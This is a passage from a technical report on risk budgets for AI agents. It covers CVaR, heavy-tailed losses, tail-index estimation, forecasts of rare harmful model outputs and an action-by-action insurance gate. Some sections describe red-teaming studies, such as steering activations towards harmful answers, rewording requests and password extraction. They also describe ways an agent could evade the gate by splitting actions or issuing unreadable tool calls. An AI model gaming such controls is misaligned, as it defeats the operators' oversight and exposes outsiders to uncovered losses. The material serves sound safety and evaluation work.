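In the running example, the loss from a single harmful event has a 99 percent quantile of $2,154 and a CVaR of $6,463. The table gives this report's own approximations of what an operator would estimate.

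| Harmful events observed | Losses in the tail | Median estimate of CVaR | Standard error of the quantile estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one year) | 10 | $4,900 (about 25% too low) | 21% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | $6,200 (5% too low) | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | $6,300 (2% too low) | 0.7% |

Simulation has the same problem, even for an operator who knows the loss distribution exactly. If the distribution is Pareto, the formula avoids this.

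*Robust Estimation and Inference for Expected Shortfall Regression with Many Regressors* (2022) shows that averaging the losses in the tail can be a poor method even when the variance is finite, because in the worst case it makes large errors more often than necessary. The paper proposes a robust estimator instead, but its comparison of the two assumes a finite variance.

### Guarantees that need a ceiling

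An operator may want an upper bound on CVaR that holds with a stated probability. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, give one for losses that never exceed a known ceiling b. For n independent losses and an accepted failure chance δ, let ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). If ε is below 1 − p, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

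CVaR_p ≤ (1 − w)·Ĉ + w·b, where w = ε/(1 − p),

and Ĉ is the sample CVaR at the stricter confidence level p + ε. If ε is 1 − p or more, the bound is simply b.

With one year's 1,000 harmful events and δ = 5 percent, ε is 3.9 percent. This is larger than the 1 percent tail, so the upper bound on CVaR is the ceiling itself. With a million events, the ceiling still has a weight of 12 percent in the bound. If the ceiling is $1 million, the upper bound is then about $128,000, while the true CVaR is about $6,300 (original calculations).

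Calculating a lower bound on CVaR, the average loss in the tail, requires only a known minimum loss, which is zero here. Data alone can therefore show that an agent exceeds a CVaR budget, but not that it stays within one. Without an assumption about how large losses can be, a loss too rare to appear in the log could add any amount to CVaR.

Recent work on training agents to minimize CVaR makes assumptions of this kind. *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (Wu, Lei and Huang, 2026) studies a method that keeps a table of estimated future costs for a finite number of situations and actions. The algorithm records the smallest and largest losses in a first pass through the training data and confines its estimate of the threshold t to the range they imply. It applies CVaR at every step rather than limiting the CVaR of the total loss.

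Wu and colleagues tested the method on daily Bitcoin trading. On later data not used in training, it returned 23.6 percent with volatility of 9.6 percent, while buying and holding returned 35.4 percent with volatility of 47.9 percent. Extreme losses would be a problem because of how they enter the training updates. At the 80 percent level, a loss x above the threshold t enters an update as 5x − 4t. At 99 percent it would enter as 100x − 99t, so a single enormous loss could outweigh everything the agent had learned. A limit based on the largest loss in the training data gives little protection if the agent can later cause a loss 100 times larger.

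### The conflict between subadditivity and robustness

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, object to CVaR on statistical grounds. They call an estimator robust if a small change in the loss distribution causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates, however large the sample. In one test with 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's derivatives portfolio, the 99 percent quantile was $8.9 million and the CVaR was $9.3 million. When they added one more loss, its effect on the quantile was limited no matter how large the loss was, but its effect on CVaR grew in proportion to its size.

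The contrast is greater with heavy tails. Adding one $1 million loss to a typical year's 1,000 losses in the running example raises the estimated 99 percent CVaR per event from about $5,000 to about $105,000 but hardly changes the quantile estimate (original calculations).

Cont and colleagues prove more generally that no weighted average of quantiles can be subadditive and also have a robust sample estimate. Such a measure is subadditive only if the weights never decrease towards the worst outcomes, but its sample estimate is robust only if the weights are zero for the most extreme outcomes.

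A quantile read directly from ranked losses is robust, but one computed from a fitted distribution may not be. If an analyst assumes losses are normal and computes the quantile from the estimated standard deviation, the effect of one extra loss grows with the square of its size.

Emmer and colleagues reply that large losses in finance and insurance are usually real, not errors in the data, and that reinsurers may even record large claims more accurately than small ones. They prefer a definition of robustness based on small measurement errors, which CVaR satisfies. If the recorded losses are wrong by $1 on average, the 99 percent CVaR is wrong by at most $100.

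This reply is convincing when the amounts are reliable, as with a mistaken payment in a ledger. It is less convincing for harm to outsiders, where the largest figures are often disputed claims, as in the lawsuit over Google's search feature. But a robust measure is stable because it ignores the largest losses, which are the ones a tail budget is meant to limit. *Trade-Off Between Robust Risk Measurement and Market Principals* (2011) also finds that robust risk measures always generate pathological financial positions, which the paper calls "Good Deals".

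### Why an infinite mean defeats every convex measure

No law-invariant convex risk measure can keep the advantages of CVaR and still be finite when a is 1 or less. Law-invariant means that the measure depends only on the probability distribution of the loss. Convex means that the risk of a weighted mix of two losses is never greater than the weighted average of their separate risks. Every coherent measure is convex, so the result also covers all law-invariant coherent measures.

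Suppose that such a measure ρ gives a finite value to a loss X that is never negative and has an infinite mean. Take n independent losses with the same distribution as X. By law-invariance each has the risk ρ(X), and by convexity their average has a risk of at most ρ(X). But when the mean is infinite, the average of n losses grows without limit as n increases. For any amount K, it exceeds K with a probability that approaches 1. Monotonicity then requires ρ(X) to be at least about K. Since K can be as large as we like, ρ(X) cannot be finite. (This is an original version of the argument. The last step also uses translation invariance and a continuity property that these measures have for bounded losses.)

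*Loss-Based Risk Measures* (2011) cites a related theorem that the natural domain of law-invariant convex measures is the set of losses with a finite mean. The pooling theorem of Chen and colleagues shows the same conflict for Pareto losses with an infinite mean. Every monotone measure assigns a pool of these losses at least as much risk as a single loss, while convexity requires the pool to have no more risk than a single loss.

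An operator facing such losses has to either assume a ceiling on them or use a risk measure that is not convex. A ceiling makes CVaR finite, but the figure then depends on the ceiling chosen. With a = 0.8 and a minimum loss of $100, the 99 percent CVaR of a single loss is about $189,000 with a ceiling of $1 million and $1.13 million with a ceiling of $1 billion (original calculations).

### Median shortfall and range value-at-risk

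Median shortfall replaces the average of the losses beyond the quantile with their median. Half of the worst 1 percent of outcomes lie above the 99.5 percent quantile, so the 99 percent median shortfall is that quantile. For Pareto losses with tail index a, it is 2^(1/a) times the 99 percent quantile, so it is finite for every a.

Range value-at-risk averages the quantiles between two confidence levels, such as 99 and 99.9 percent. Cont and colleagues propose this kind of average because it is robust. They note that if the upper level excludes less than one observation, the estimate is indistinguishable from the ordinary estimate of CVaR. An upper level of 99.9 percent therefore makes little difference until the operator has well over 1,000 observations.

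The table compares the measures for the annual loss in the running example, using the first-order approximation from the previous section.

| Measure at 99 percent | Annual figure | Finite for | Always subadditive | Years whose severity has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | $515,000 | every a | no | worse than 1 in 100 |
| Median shortfall | $642,000 | every a | no | worse than 1 in 200 |
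| Range value-at-risk, up to 99.9 percent | $685,000 | every a | no | worse than 1 in 1,000 |
| CVaR | $946,000 | a above 1 | yes | none |

Neither alternative guarantees that separate agents' budgets add up to a safe total, and both allow rare disasters. By this report's own calculation, a failure with a 0.05 percent annual chance of costing $50 million would add about $2.5 million to CVaR but very little to the other three measures.

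### Checking a CVaR forecast

A forecast is easiest to check if there is a score whose expected value is lowest when the forecast is correct. Squared error is such a score for the mean, and Emmer and colleagues explain that a weighted absolute error is one for a quantile. A measure with such a score is called elicitable.

CVaR is not elicitable, as an example shows. Agent A loses $10,000 every month. Agent B loses nothing with probability 75 percent and $20,000 with probability 25 percent. Both have a 50 percent CVaR of $10,000. If a coin toss decides each month which agent runs, the worst half of outcomes contains losses of $20,000 a quarter of the time and $10,000 otherwise, so CVaR is $12,500. A forecast's expected score under the coin toss is the average of its expected scores for the two agents. Any scoring rule that gives $10,000 the best expected score for each agent therefore also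 gives it the best expected score for the coin toss, where the correct forecast is $12,500.

The quantile and CVaR are elicitable as a pair. If v is the forecast of the quantile and e the forecast of CVaR, one suitable score for an outcome L is

ln(e) + [v + max(L − v, 0)/(1 − p)] / e, for e > 0.

By the minimization formula, the expected value of the bracket is lowest when v is the quantile, where it equals CVaR. If we call that value C, the expected score is ln(e) + C/e, which is lowest at e = C. Emmer and colleagues describe a related two-step approach, in which the analyst checks the quantile and then the average loss beyond it.

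Heavy tails also slow comparisons between CVaR forecasts. When the loss L is very large, the difference between two forecasts' scores grows in proportion to L, so one extreme loss can determine which forecast looks better. For two quantile forecasts, the difference in scores can't exceed the difference between the forecasts, however large L is.

Checking a CVaR forecast directly against actual losses is no easier. In the running example, the 99 percent CVaR of the daily loss is about $13,500. The operator sees three or four breaches of the 99 percent daily limit a year, and in a typical year the average loss on those days would be less than $10,000 (original calculations). An operator who compared the two figures would usually conclude that the forecast was too cautious, even though it was correct.

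### The Basel precedent

The Basel Committee replaced a quantile with CVaR in the models that banks use to set capital against trading losses, moving from 99 percent value-at-risk to 97.5 percent expected shortfall. The lower confidence level keeps the requirement almost unchanged for normally distributed losses, at 2.34 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.33.

For Pareto losses, the ratio of the new measure to the old one is 0.4^(1/a)·a/(a − 1). It is 1.1 at a = 3, 1.6 at a = 1.5 and 2.8 at a = 1.2. In the running example, switching to the new measure would raise the annual budget from $515,000 to about $651,000 (original calculations). The new rule therefore raises capital requirements more where tails are heavier, as long as the bank's model captures the tail.

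Not all regulators have adopted expected shortfall. In *Robustness issues on risk measures*, Wang reported in 2018 that the Basel rules used both value-at-risk and expected shortfall, the European Union's insurance rules used value-at-risk, and the Swiss solvency test for insurers used expected shortfall.

The Basel change is also an imperfect guide for AI agents because it concerns trading losses, which banks can observe every day. Agent failures are more like operational losses, and most of the tail indices Moscadelli estimated for those were below 1. Taken literally, those estimates imply that expected shortfall is infinite at any confidence level.

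## Estimating the tail from limited data

The last three sections assumed the tail index was known. An operator has to estimate it from a log of past losses, and the losses that matter most for the budget are usually larger than any in the log. In the running example, a 99 percent limit on the annual loss depends on the loss that only one harmful event in 100,000 exceeds, about $215,000. A year's log holds 1,000 harmful events, the largest of which typically costs about $10,000. The operator therefore has to extrapolate to a loss more than 20 times the largest on record.

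### Peaks over threshold

The standard method sets aside the ordinary losses and fits a distribution only to losses above a high threshold u. Statisticians call it peaks over threshold, and *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) traces it to work in the early 1970s. It rests on the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) applies to bank losses. For most common distributions, the amount by which a loss exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

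P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. For losses with a power-law tail, ξ equals 1/a. As ξ approaches zero, the distribution becomes exponential. When ξ is positive, moments of order 1/ξ and higher do not exist (Embrechts, Frey and McNeil, 2005). The variance is therefore infinite when ξ ≥ 1/2, and the mean is infinite when ξ ≥ 1. These limits correspond to a = 2 and a = 1.

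Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that k = 50 of the year's n = 1,000 losses lie above it. In the running example, this threshold is about $737. The operator then chooses the values of ξ and σ that make the 50 excesses most likely. The true values are ξ = 0.67 and σ = $491.

To extrapolate, the operator multiplies the share of losses above the threshold, k/n, by the fitted distribution. Setting the result equal to 1 − p and solving for the loss gives

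quantile = u + (σ/ξ)·[((1 − p)·n/k)^(−ξ) − 1],

and, if ξ is below 1,

CVaR = (quantile + σ − ξu) / (1 − ξ).

With the true values, the method correctly gives $215,000 as the loss that one event in 100,000 exceeds. *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory* (McNeil, 1997) applies the method to Danish fire insurance losses, because reinsurers who cover only the largest claims need to price them.

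### The Hill estimator

If the losses follow an exact power law above u, a simpler estimate is available. The logarithm of X/u then has an exponential distribution with rate a, because

P(ln(X/u) > t) = P(X > u·e^t) = e^(−at).

Its mean is 1/a. The Hill estimator is the reciprocal of the observed average:

â = k / [ln(X₁/u) + … + ln(X_k/u)],

where X₁ to X_k are the k largest losses and u is the next largest. An average of k exponential variables has a relative standard error of 1/√k, so the standard error of â is about a/√k.

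If the 50 largest losses give an estimate of 1.5 for a, the standard error is 0.21 and the 95 percent interval is 1.08 to 1.92. The CVaR multiplier, a/(a − 1), could then be anywhere from about 2 to 13. The loss exceeded by one event in 100,000 could range from $63,000 to $1.9 million, and the average loss beyond that level from $130,000 to $24 million (original calculations).

The top of that range is sensitive to small changes in the interval. For exact Pareto losses, the sum of logarithms follows a gamma distribution, which gives a slightly different 95 percent interval of 1.11 to 1.94. This lowers the largest multiplier from 13 to 10.

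Fitting the full generalized Pareto distribution gives a much wider interval because the operator must also estimate σ. The usual large-sample standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.24 here. The 95 percent interval for ξ is then 0.2 to 1.1, so a could be anything from 0.9 to 4.9. On this evidence alone, the operator couldn't tell whether either the mean or the variance is finite. The Hill estimator is more precise only because it assumes an exact power law from the threshold onwards.

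More data narrows the estimate slowly. The operator would need about 310 losses above the threshold to narrow the multiplier's estimated range to between 2.5 and 4. At 50 such losses a year, that would take more than six years (calculated for this report).

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold leaves more losses to work with, as the table shows for the running example (original calculations).

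| Losses above the threshold | Threshold | 95% interval for a | CVaR multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2,154 | 0.6 to 2.4 | 1.7 to infinite |
| 50 | $737 | 1.1 to 1.9 | 2.1 to 13 |
| 200 | $292 | 1.3 to 1.7 | 2.4 to 4.4 |

The last row is attractive only because the example's losses follow a power law down to $100. Real losses may not, in which case a low threshold biases the estimate towards the shape of the ordinary losses. *Data-Driven Risk Measurement by SV-GARCH-EVT Model* (2022) describes this trade-off between bias and variance as unsolved. According to *Pareto models for risk management* (2019), distributions in practice are Pareto only very far into the tail, perhaps above the 99.9 percent quantile. A log of 1,000 losses would contain only about one loss above that quantile.

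A common aid is the mean-excess plot, which shows the average excess over each possible threshold. The plot is flat for exponential losses and slopes upwards for heavy-tailed ones. For Pareto losses, the average excess over a threshold u is u/(a − 1), which is twice the threshold in the running example. This is linear in u, so an operator could look for the point where the plot becomes a straight line. But when a is 2 or less, each point on the plot is an average with infinite variance, and the right-hand end shifts sharply with every large loss.

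*The Uncertain Shape of Grey Swans* (2020) describes a Bayesian method that averages the estimates from several thresholds instead of relying on one. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* suggests that the best threshold may depend on the purpose of the analysis, since an analyst who needs a single quantile does not need a model that fits the whole tail. For a risk budget, it seems sensible to report the limit calculated at each of several thresholds. If the limit varies widely, the data do not support any single figure.

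### Power law or lognormal

The disagreement over data breaches in an earlier section was about whether their sizes followed a power law or a lognormal distribution. An operator with one year of losses can't settle that question for an agent either. A lognormal distribution with a median of $38 and a standard deviation of 1.8 for the logarithm of the loss matches the running example at two points. Under both distributions, one event in 20 exceeds $737 and one in 1,000 exceeds $10,000. The table compares them at larger losses (original calculations).

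| Share of events above it | Pareto loss | Lognormal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2,154 | $2,520 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $215,000 | $83,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million | $201,000 |

The average loss beyond the 1-in-100,000 level differs even more, at $646,000 for the Pareto distribution and $134,000 for the lognormal.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the data favour one distribution over another. If the losses follow a Pareto distribution, the 50 largest losses of a year will typically favour it over the lognormal by a factor of only about 2. A factor of 20 requires about 190 such losses, which take nearly four years to collect. It takes longer if the operator also has to fit the lognormal's parameters (original calculations).

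The Hill estimator provides weaker evidence. Applied to 1,000 losses from this lognormal, it would give a tail index of about 1.0 from the largest 200, 1.3 from the largest 50 and 1.6 from the largest 10. An estimate that keeps rising with the threshold suggests a tail thinner than a power law. But with only ten losses the standard error is about 0.5, so the rise from 1.3 to 1.6 could easily be chance. An operator therefore has to choose between the two distributions partly by considering how the agent does damage, and should probably budget for the power law if it can't be ruled out.

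### Forecasting a model's worst behaviour

Developers of language models face a similar problem before any money is lost. They can test thousands of prompts, but users will send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a forecast that works even if no test prompt produces a failure. For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour, then convert it to a score:

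ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p, from −2.6 when p is one in a million to 0.4 when p is one half. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ increases among the highest scores. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test prompt in 100 scores above −2.5 and one in 1,000 scores above −2.0. Along the line, the score rises by 0.5 each time prompts become ten times rarer, so one prompt in 100,000 should score above −1.0. A score of −2.5 means the prompt has a probability p of about 5 in a million of producing the behaviour, and a score of −1.0 means p is about 7 percent.

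Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. The method relies on only ten scores, so its forecast is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test set.

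These are risk scores, not money losses. A forecast that some prompt will have a 7 percent chance of producing a harmful answer does not measure what that answer will cost. Losses also have no natural upper limit, unlike probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. But if the score were the logarithm of a dollar loss, the same straight line would be a power law, and its steepness would be the tail index.

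### Why the forecast goes wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the error of this forecast into three main parts.

The rank term comes from chance. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but its true rarity varies randomly and, on a logarithmic scale, is greater than that on average. The fitted line is therefore usually too steep and the forecast too high. This term has the same distribution for every model, apart from the scale of the model's tail.

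The curvature term depends on the shape of the tail. If the scores rise faster than a straight line as prompts get rarer, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high. The remaining term, which Schwarzer and Niekum call occupancy, covers inputs missing from the test set. If deployment contains a rare and risky kind of prompt that the test set lacks, the line describes only the other prompts and the forecast can be far too low.

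One study tested eleven language models, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, on real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic. The risk score came from the probability that the response began with an offensive word. Forecasts of the maximum probability based on 44 test prompts were too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models got larger.

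A test set of 44 prompts is very small, and forecasts can be either too low or too high. In a separate analysis of a similar score, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that some scores have an upper limit that the worst deployment prompts approach, so the real tail flattens while the extrapolated line keeps rising.

If common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no forecasting method can supply what is missing, so Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error on the simulated deployment. To stop the model from becoming more predictable by becoming riskier, they blocked any adjustment that would directly raise an input's score.

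In a game where users tried to extract a password from a language model, this training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell about eightfold. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut the squared error by less than a factor of 6. In a simulated grid with rare traps, this training cut it by a factor of 14, about the same as the factor of 15 from ordinary training for better performance.

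Schwarzer and Niekum built both settings so that the original forecast would usually miss a rare kind of input, which left much room for improvement. Their first training runs on the toxic prompts broke the models, which often replied with strings of asterisks. A gentler version kept the replies normal and cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Nobody has yet shown that such training makes financial losses easier to forecast for agents with tools.

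### Importance sampling

An operator can also try to observe rare failures directly. Estimating a failure's probability to within about 10 percent takes around 100 failures, so random testing needs about 100 million runs for a one-in-a-million failure. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then weighting each result by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. If a response has a probability of 1 percent under the altered distribution and 0.0001 percent under the original, its weight is one ten-thousandth.

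Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made the altered system by shifting a language model's internal activations towards harmful answers. They then estimated how often the unaltered model would comply with each of 313 harmful requests. The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Many requests produced harmful answers, but only rarely. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully on a single attempt, but 74 percent at least once in 10,000 attempts.

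The method needs access to the model's weights and an automated judge of harm, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single question-and-answer exchanges. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, far too low for 10,000 direct samples to confirm. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require building a second model. It pauses generation at intervals, copies the partial responses that seem most likely to end in failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts how much each remaining response counts in the estimate to compensate. The estimate is correct on average however the method chooses which responses to copy, but a poor choice makes it noisier.

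A more serious danger is that the altered system never produces some kind of failure. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the estimate can then be far too low while its measured error looks small. To illustrate the theorem with an example made for this report, suppose a failure occurs when a standard normal variable is above 4 or below −3. A tester who knows only about the region above 4 would sample around 4 and report a probability of about 3 in 100,000. The true probability is 44 times higher, and even a million samples would almost certainly include no value below −3.

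Language models pose the same problem when risky inputs are hard to find. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if a search finds no such input, the resulting estimate will probably be zero. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing severe failures can be dangerous even in an evaluation, so testers may also have reasons to limit their search.

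The usual method, exponential tilting, fails for money losses. It multiplies the density of a loss x by e^(θx) to make large losses more common. *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (2023) explains that this requires the average of e^(θX) to be finite, but for a power law that average is infinite whenever θ is above zero. Arief and colleagues list alternatives for heavy tails, such as mixing in deliberate "big jumps".

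When the distribution is known, importance sampling can make simulated averages converge faster. In the running example, a simulation could draw losses from a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.5 instead of 1.5. A loss of x then has a weight of 300/x, so every weighted loss equals the true mean of $300. If the sampling index is 1 or more, the weighted losses still have infinite variance (original calculations). Importance sampling only speeds up calculations from an assumed tail index and gives no evidence about whether that index is right.

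### When the agent changes

All these methods assume that future losses will resemble past ones, but agents change quickly. A model update can remove old mistakes and introduce new ones, a new tool changes what a mistake can affect, and new users make different requests. The six years of data required for a reasonable estimate of the CVaR multiplier would therefore come from many different systems.

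A small change can greatly increase the risk of extreme losses. Suppose the agent in the running example gets a new tool that causes 1 percent of its harmful events, and losses from those events have a tail index of 0.8 instead of 1.5. Losses above $215,000 become about three times as common, and the mean loss becomes infinite. Yet the new tool would cause only about ten of the next year's 1,000 harmful events and about two of the 50 largest (original calculations), so the Hill estimate would barely change.

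A change in users can have a similar effect even if the agent stays the same. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 percent. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack more than quadrupled the squared forecast error. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that, if the deployment is large enough, two input distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases.

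Discarding old losses widens the interval for a. A single quarter of the running example contains about a dozen losses above $737, which gives an interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.3. If only the mix of tasks has changed, an operator can keep the old losses and give more weight to those from tasks that have become more common. Reweighting doesn't help with a tool the agent has never used. Testing after each update helps detect common problems, but 1,000 test actions without harm are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a harm rate as high as 3 in 1,000, three times the rate in the example. The guarantees for reserves in the next section also need large samples.

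### Allowing for error in the budget

An operator who puts the best estimate of a into the formulas ignores all this uncertainty. The table shows how different ways of allowing for it would change the running example's limits. The figures are original calculations for a case in which the 50 largest losses give a Hill estimate of exactly 1.5, the operator knows the average of the smaller losses and how often losses exceed $737, and the agent does not change.

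| Approach | Tail index | 99% quantile of annual loss | 99% CVaR of annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate only | 1.5 | $515,000 | $946,000 |
| Upper confidence limit (95%, one-sided) | 1.15 | $1.6 million | $9.6 million |
| Range of tail indices | 1.08 to 1.92 | $340,000 to $2.3 million | $400,000 to $25 million |
| Weak prior on a | averaged | $690,000 | infinite |
| Prior centred on 1 | averaged | $1.2 million | infinite |

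An upper confidence limit on the loss uses the lowest tail index that the data reasonably allow. This method is simple and needs no outside judgement, but it triples the quantile limit and multiplies the CVaR limit by ten. Whether that is too cautious depends on how much harm overestimating and underestimating the loss would each do. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods of estimating rare outputs under different penalties. A method that tended to overestimate could score better than a less biased one when the penalty for underestimating was much larger. Underestimating is similarly the more harmful error for a deployer that a large loss would ruin.

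Reporting a range of tail indices shows the uncertainty but doesn't set a limit. An operator could require the agent to stay within budget across the whole range, which amounts to using the lowest index. The range also helps compare risk measures. Here the quantile varies by a factor of about seven and CVaR by about 60, so the data support a quantile budget much better than a CVaR budget.

With a prior, the operator states how plausible each tail index is before seeing the data, updates those plausibilities with the data, and averages the chance of a breach over the result. The weak prior in the table (proportional to 1/a) leaves the estimate centred on 1.5. The stronger prior is centred on 1, roughly the tail index of bank losses in Moscadelli's study, and counts as much as 25 additional tail losses. Such a prior is a reasonable way to use evidence from other fields when an agent has little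 history, but the operator has to justify treating the agent's losses as comparable.

Both priors make CVaR infinite because they leave some probability that a is 1 or less, although with the weak prior and 50 tail losses that probability is only about 0.4 percent. Even if the prior rules out those values, the average of the multiplier a/(a − 1) is still infinite if the prior gives appreciable weight to values just above 1, because the multiplier grows so fast there. The operator would have to set a floor on a, such as 1.1. The CVaR limit would then depend heavily on that floor, and 50 losses provide little evidence for choosing it.

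## Enforcing a budget action by action

To decide whether an agent may send its next payment under an annual limit, the operator needs software that estimates the risk of each action before it happens and tracks the remaining budget. Chen's two papers of May 2026 describe such a system in detail. Its accounting is sound, but its standard pricing method assigns an infinite price to the risk of uncapped power-law losses, and its reserves can add up to far more than the agent could plausibly lose.

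### How the gate works

Chen calls the amount of risk budget an action uses its toll. The toll is the risk measure of the loss that would follow from the action, minus the same measure for the safe default. Both calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way afterwards. If the result is negative, the toll is set to zero, so an agent cannot gain extra budget by reducing risk. The contract fixes the safe default in advance because an operator who could choose it later might pick a risky one to lower the action's toll.

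In Chen's *Insuring Every Action*, software handles each proposed action in three steps. It first sorts the action into one of seven classes and calculates a reserve, which is the estimated loss plus a safety margin. If the reserve fits in the remaining budget, the software deducts it and issues a signed permission. Just before the action runs, the software checks that nothing relevant has changed since it calculated the reserve. If another program has altered the database, for example, the software must recalculate the reserve or fall back on the safe default. The language model cannot skip these steps because it never holds the credentials for the database or payment system.

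Three classes of action need no reserve: reading data, adding new records and making payments below a fixed cap. The other four have fallbacks. The software replaces a change to existing records with a preview, a deletion with a log entry and a large payment with a draft for approval. For commitments to outsiders, it refers the decision to a person.

### What the budget theorem guarantees

Chen's budget theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every reserve is at least as large as the true toll it covers. The gate only executes actions whose reserves fit in the remaining budget, so the reserves of all executed actions add up to no more than the starting budget B₀. Therefore

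P(total toll of executed actions ≤ B₀) ≥ 1 − δ.

The theorem limits the total toll, which can be very different from the total loss. Suppose the risk measure is the expected loss. Each action in the running example then has a toll of $0.30, and a budget of $300,000 allows all million actions. The total toll is certain to stay within the budget, but the actual loss exceeds $300,000 in roughly one year in three (an original calculation). Chen also does not claim that tolls make an agent safer overall. A toll on one action might push the agent towards others that turn out worse, or leave it with nothing useful to do.

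*Insuring Every Action* adds a guarantee about losses themselves. Each reserve must cover the extra loss from its action except with a small probability, and these probabilities must add up to at most α. By the union bound, the chance that at least one reserve falls short is at most α. So with probability at least 1 − α, cumulative losses never exceed cumulative reserves, however strongly the losses depend on each other.

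### Splitting one action into many

If each action incurs a toll, an agent might reduce its total toll by splitting a large action into small ones. Chen prevents this by basing tolls on cumulative exposure, such as the total refunded to one customer within a set period. If Φ(E) is the total toll for exposure E, an action that raises exposure from E₁ to E₂ incurs a toll of Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁). When the tolls for a series of actions are added, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the difference between the final and starting values of Φ. Ten small refunds therefore incur the same total toll as a single refund of their combined amount.

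This cancellation is simple algebra, but applying it requires two substantive assumptions. The software must be able to observe exposure and update it before the next action, and risk must depend on earlier actions only through cumulative exposure and other facts that splitting cannot reset. If the order of actions also affects risk, an agent may still be able to lower its total toll by rearranging them.

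Chen tested a case in which a single $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, exceeding the budget of 500. Under the first version of the rules, ten $50 coupons needed no reserve because each was within the cap on small payments. A revised version set the reserve at Φ(E) = 1.5 × (E − 50) for combined exposure E above $50, so the ten coupons also needed 675. If the agent issued them one at a time, seven would still get through before the budget ran out (an original calculation). The revised rules therefore calculate the reserve for the whole set before allowing any of the coupons.

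Splitting is harder to prevent when an operator can spread actions across several accounts, each with its own exposure record. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes that the contract add up exposure across everything under common control, including separate sessions, related companies and proxy agents. The proof assumes that the operator cannot hide its control of any of them.

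Heavier tails make this rule more important. If exposure is the number of actions and Φ is the 99 percent quantile of the annual loss, the earlier comparison of separate budgets for 50 agents also applies to 50 accounts. Splitting raises the total toll at the running example's tail index, so the operator has no reason to do it, but at an index of 0.8 it cuts the toll by more than half.

An agent can also avoid tolls by making tool calls the software cannot read. In one refund test, about 36 percent of calls from the model Kimi-K2.5 were invalid. If the contract treats these failures as safe and charges nothing for them, an operator gains from an unreliable model whenever the average toll exceeds the value of a successful action plus the cost of a failed one. Chen shows that charging at least the average toll for each failure removes this incentive.

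### Tests in four environments

Chen tested the gate on database changes, simulated customer refunds, and published logs of retail and airline service agents. For each environment, Chen reports "Capital@50", the smallest budget at which the gate allows half of what the agent proposes. In every environment except the database, riskier actions count more toward that half.

| Environment | Test material | Capital@50 |
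|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | 5 simulated scenarios | 289 |
| Retail service | 30 published logs | 576 |
| Airline service | 30 published logs | 1,014 |
| Database changes | 360 recorded runs by three models | 6,457 |

The highest figure is 22 times the lowest. Chen attributes the order to how hard the worst actions are to undo, since a refund has a fixed maximum but a deleted table may be gone for good. The paper is inconsistent about the database figure. One passage puts it above the tested range of budgets but also reports that the gate released up to 55 percent of the proposed actions within that range.

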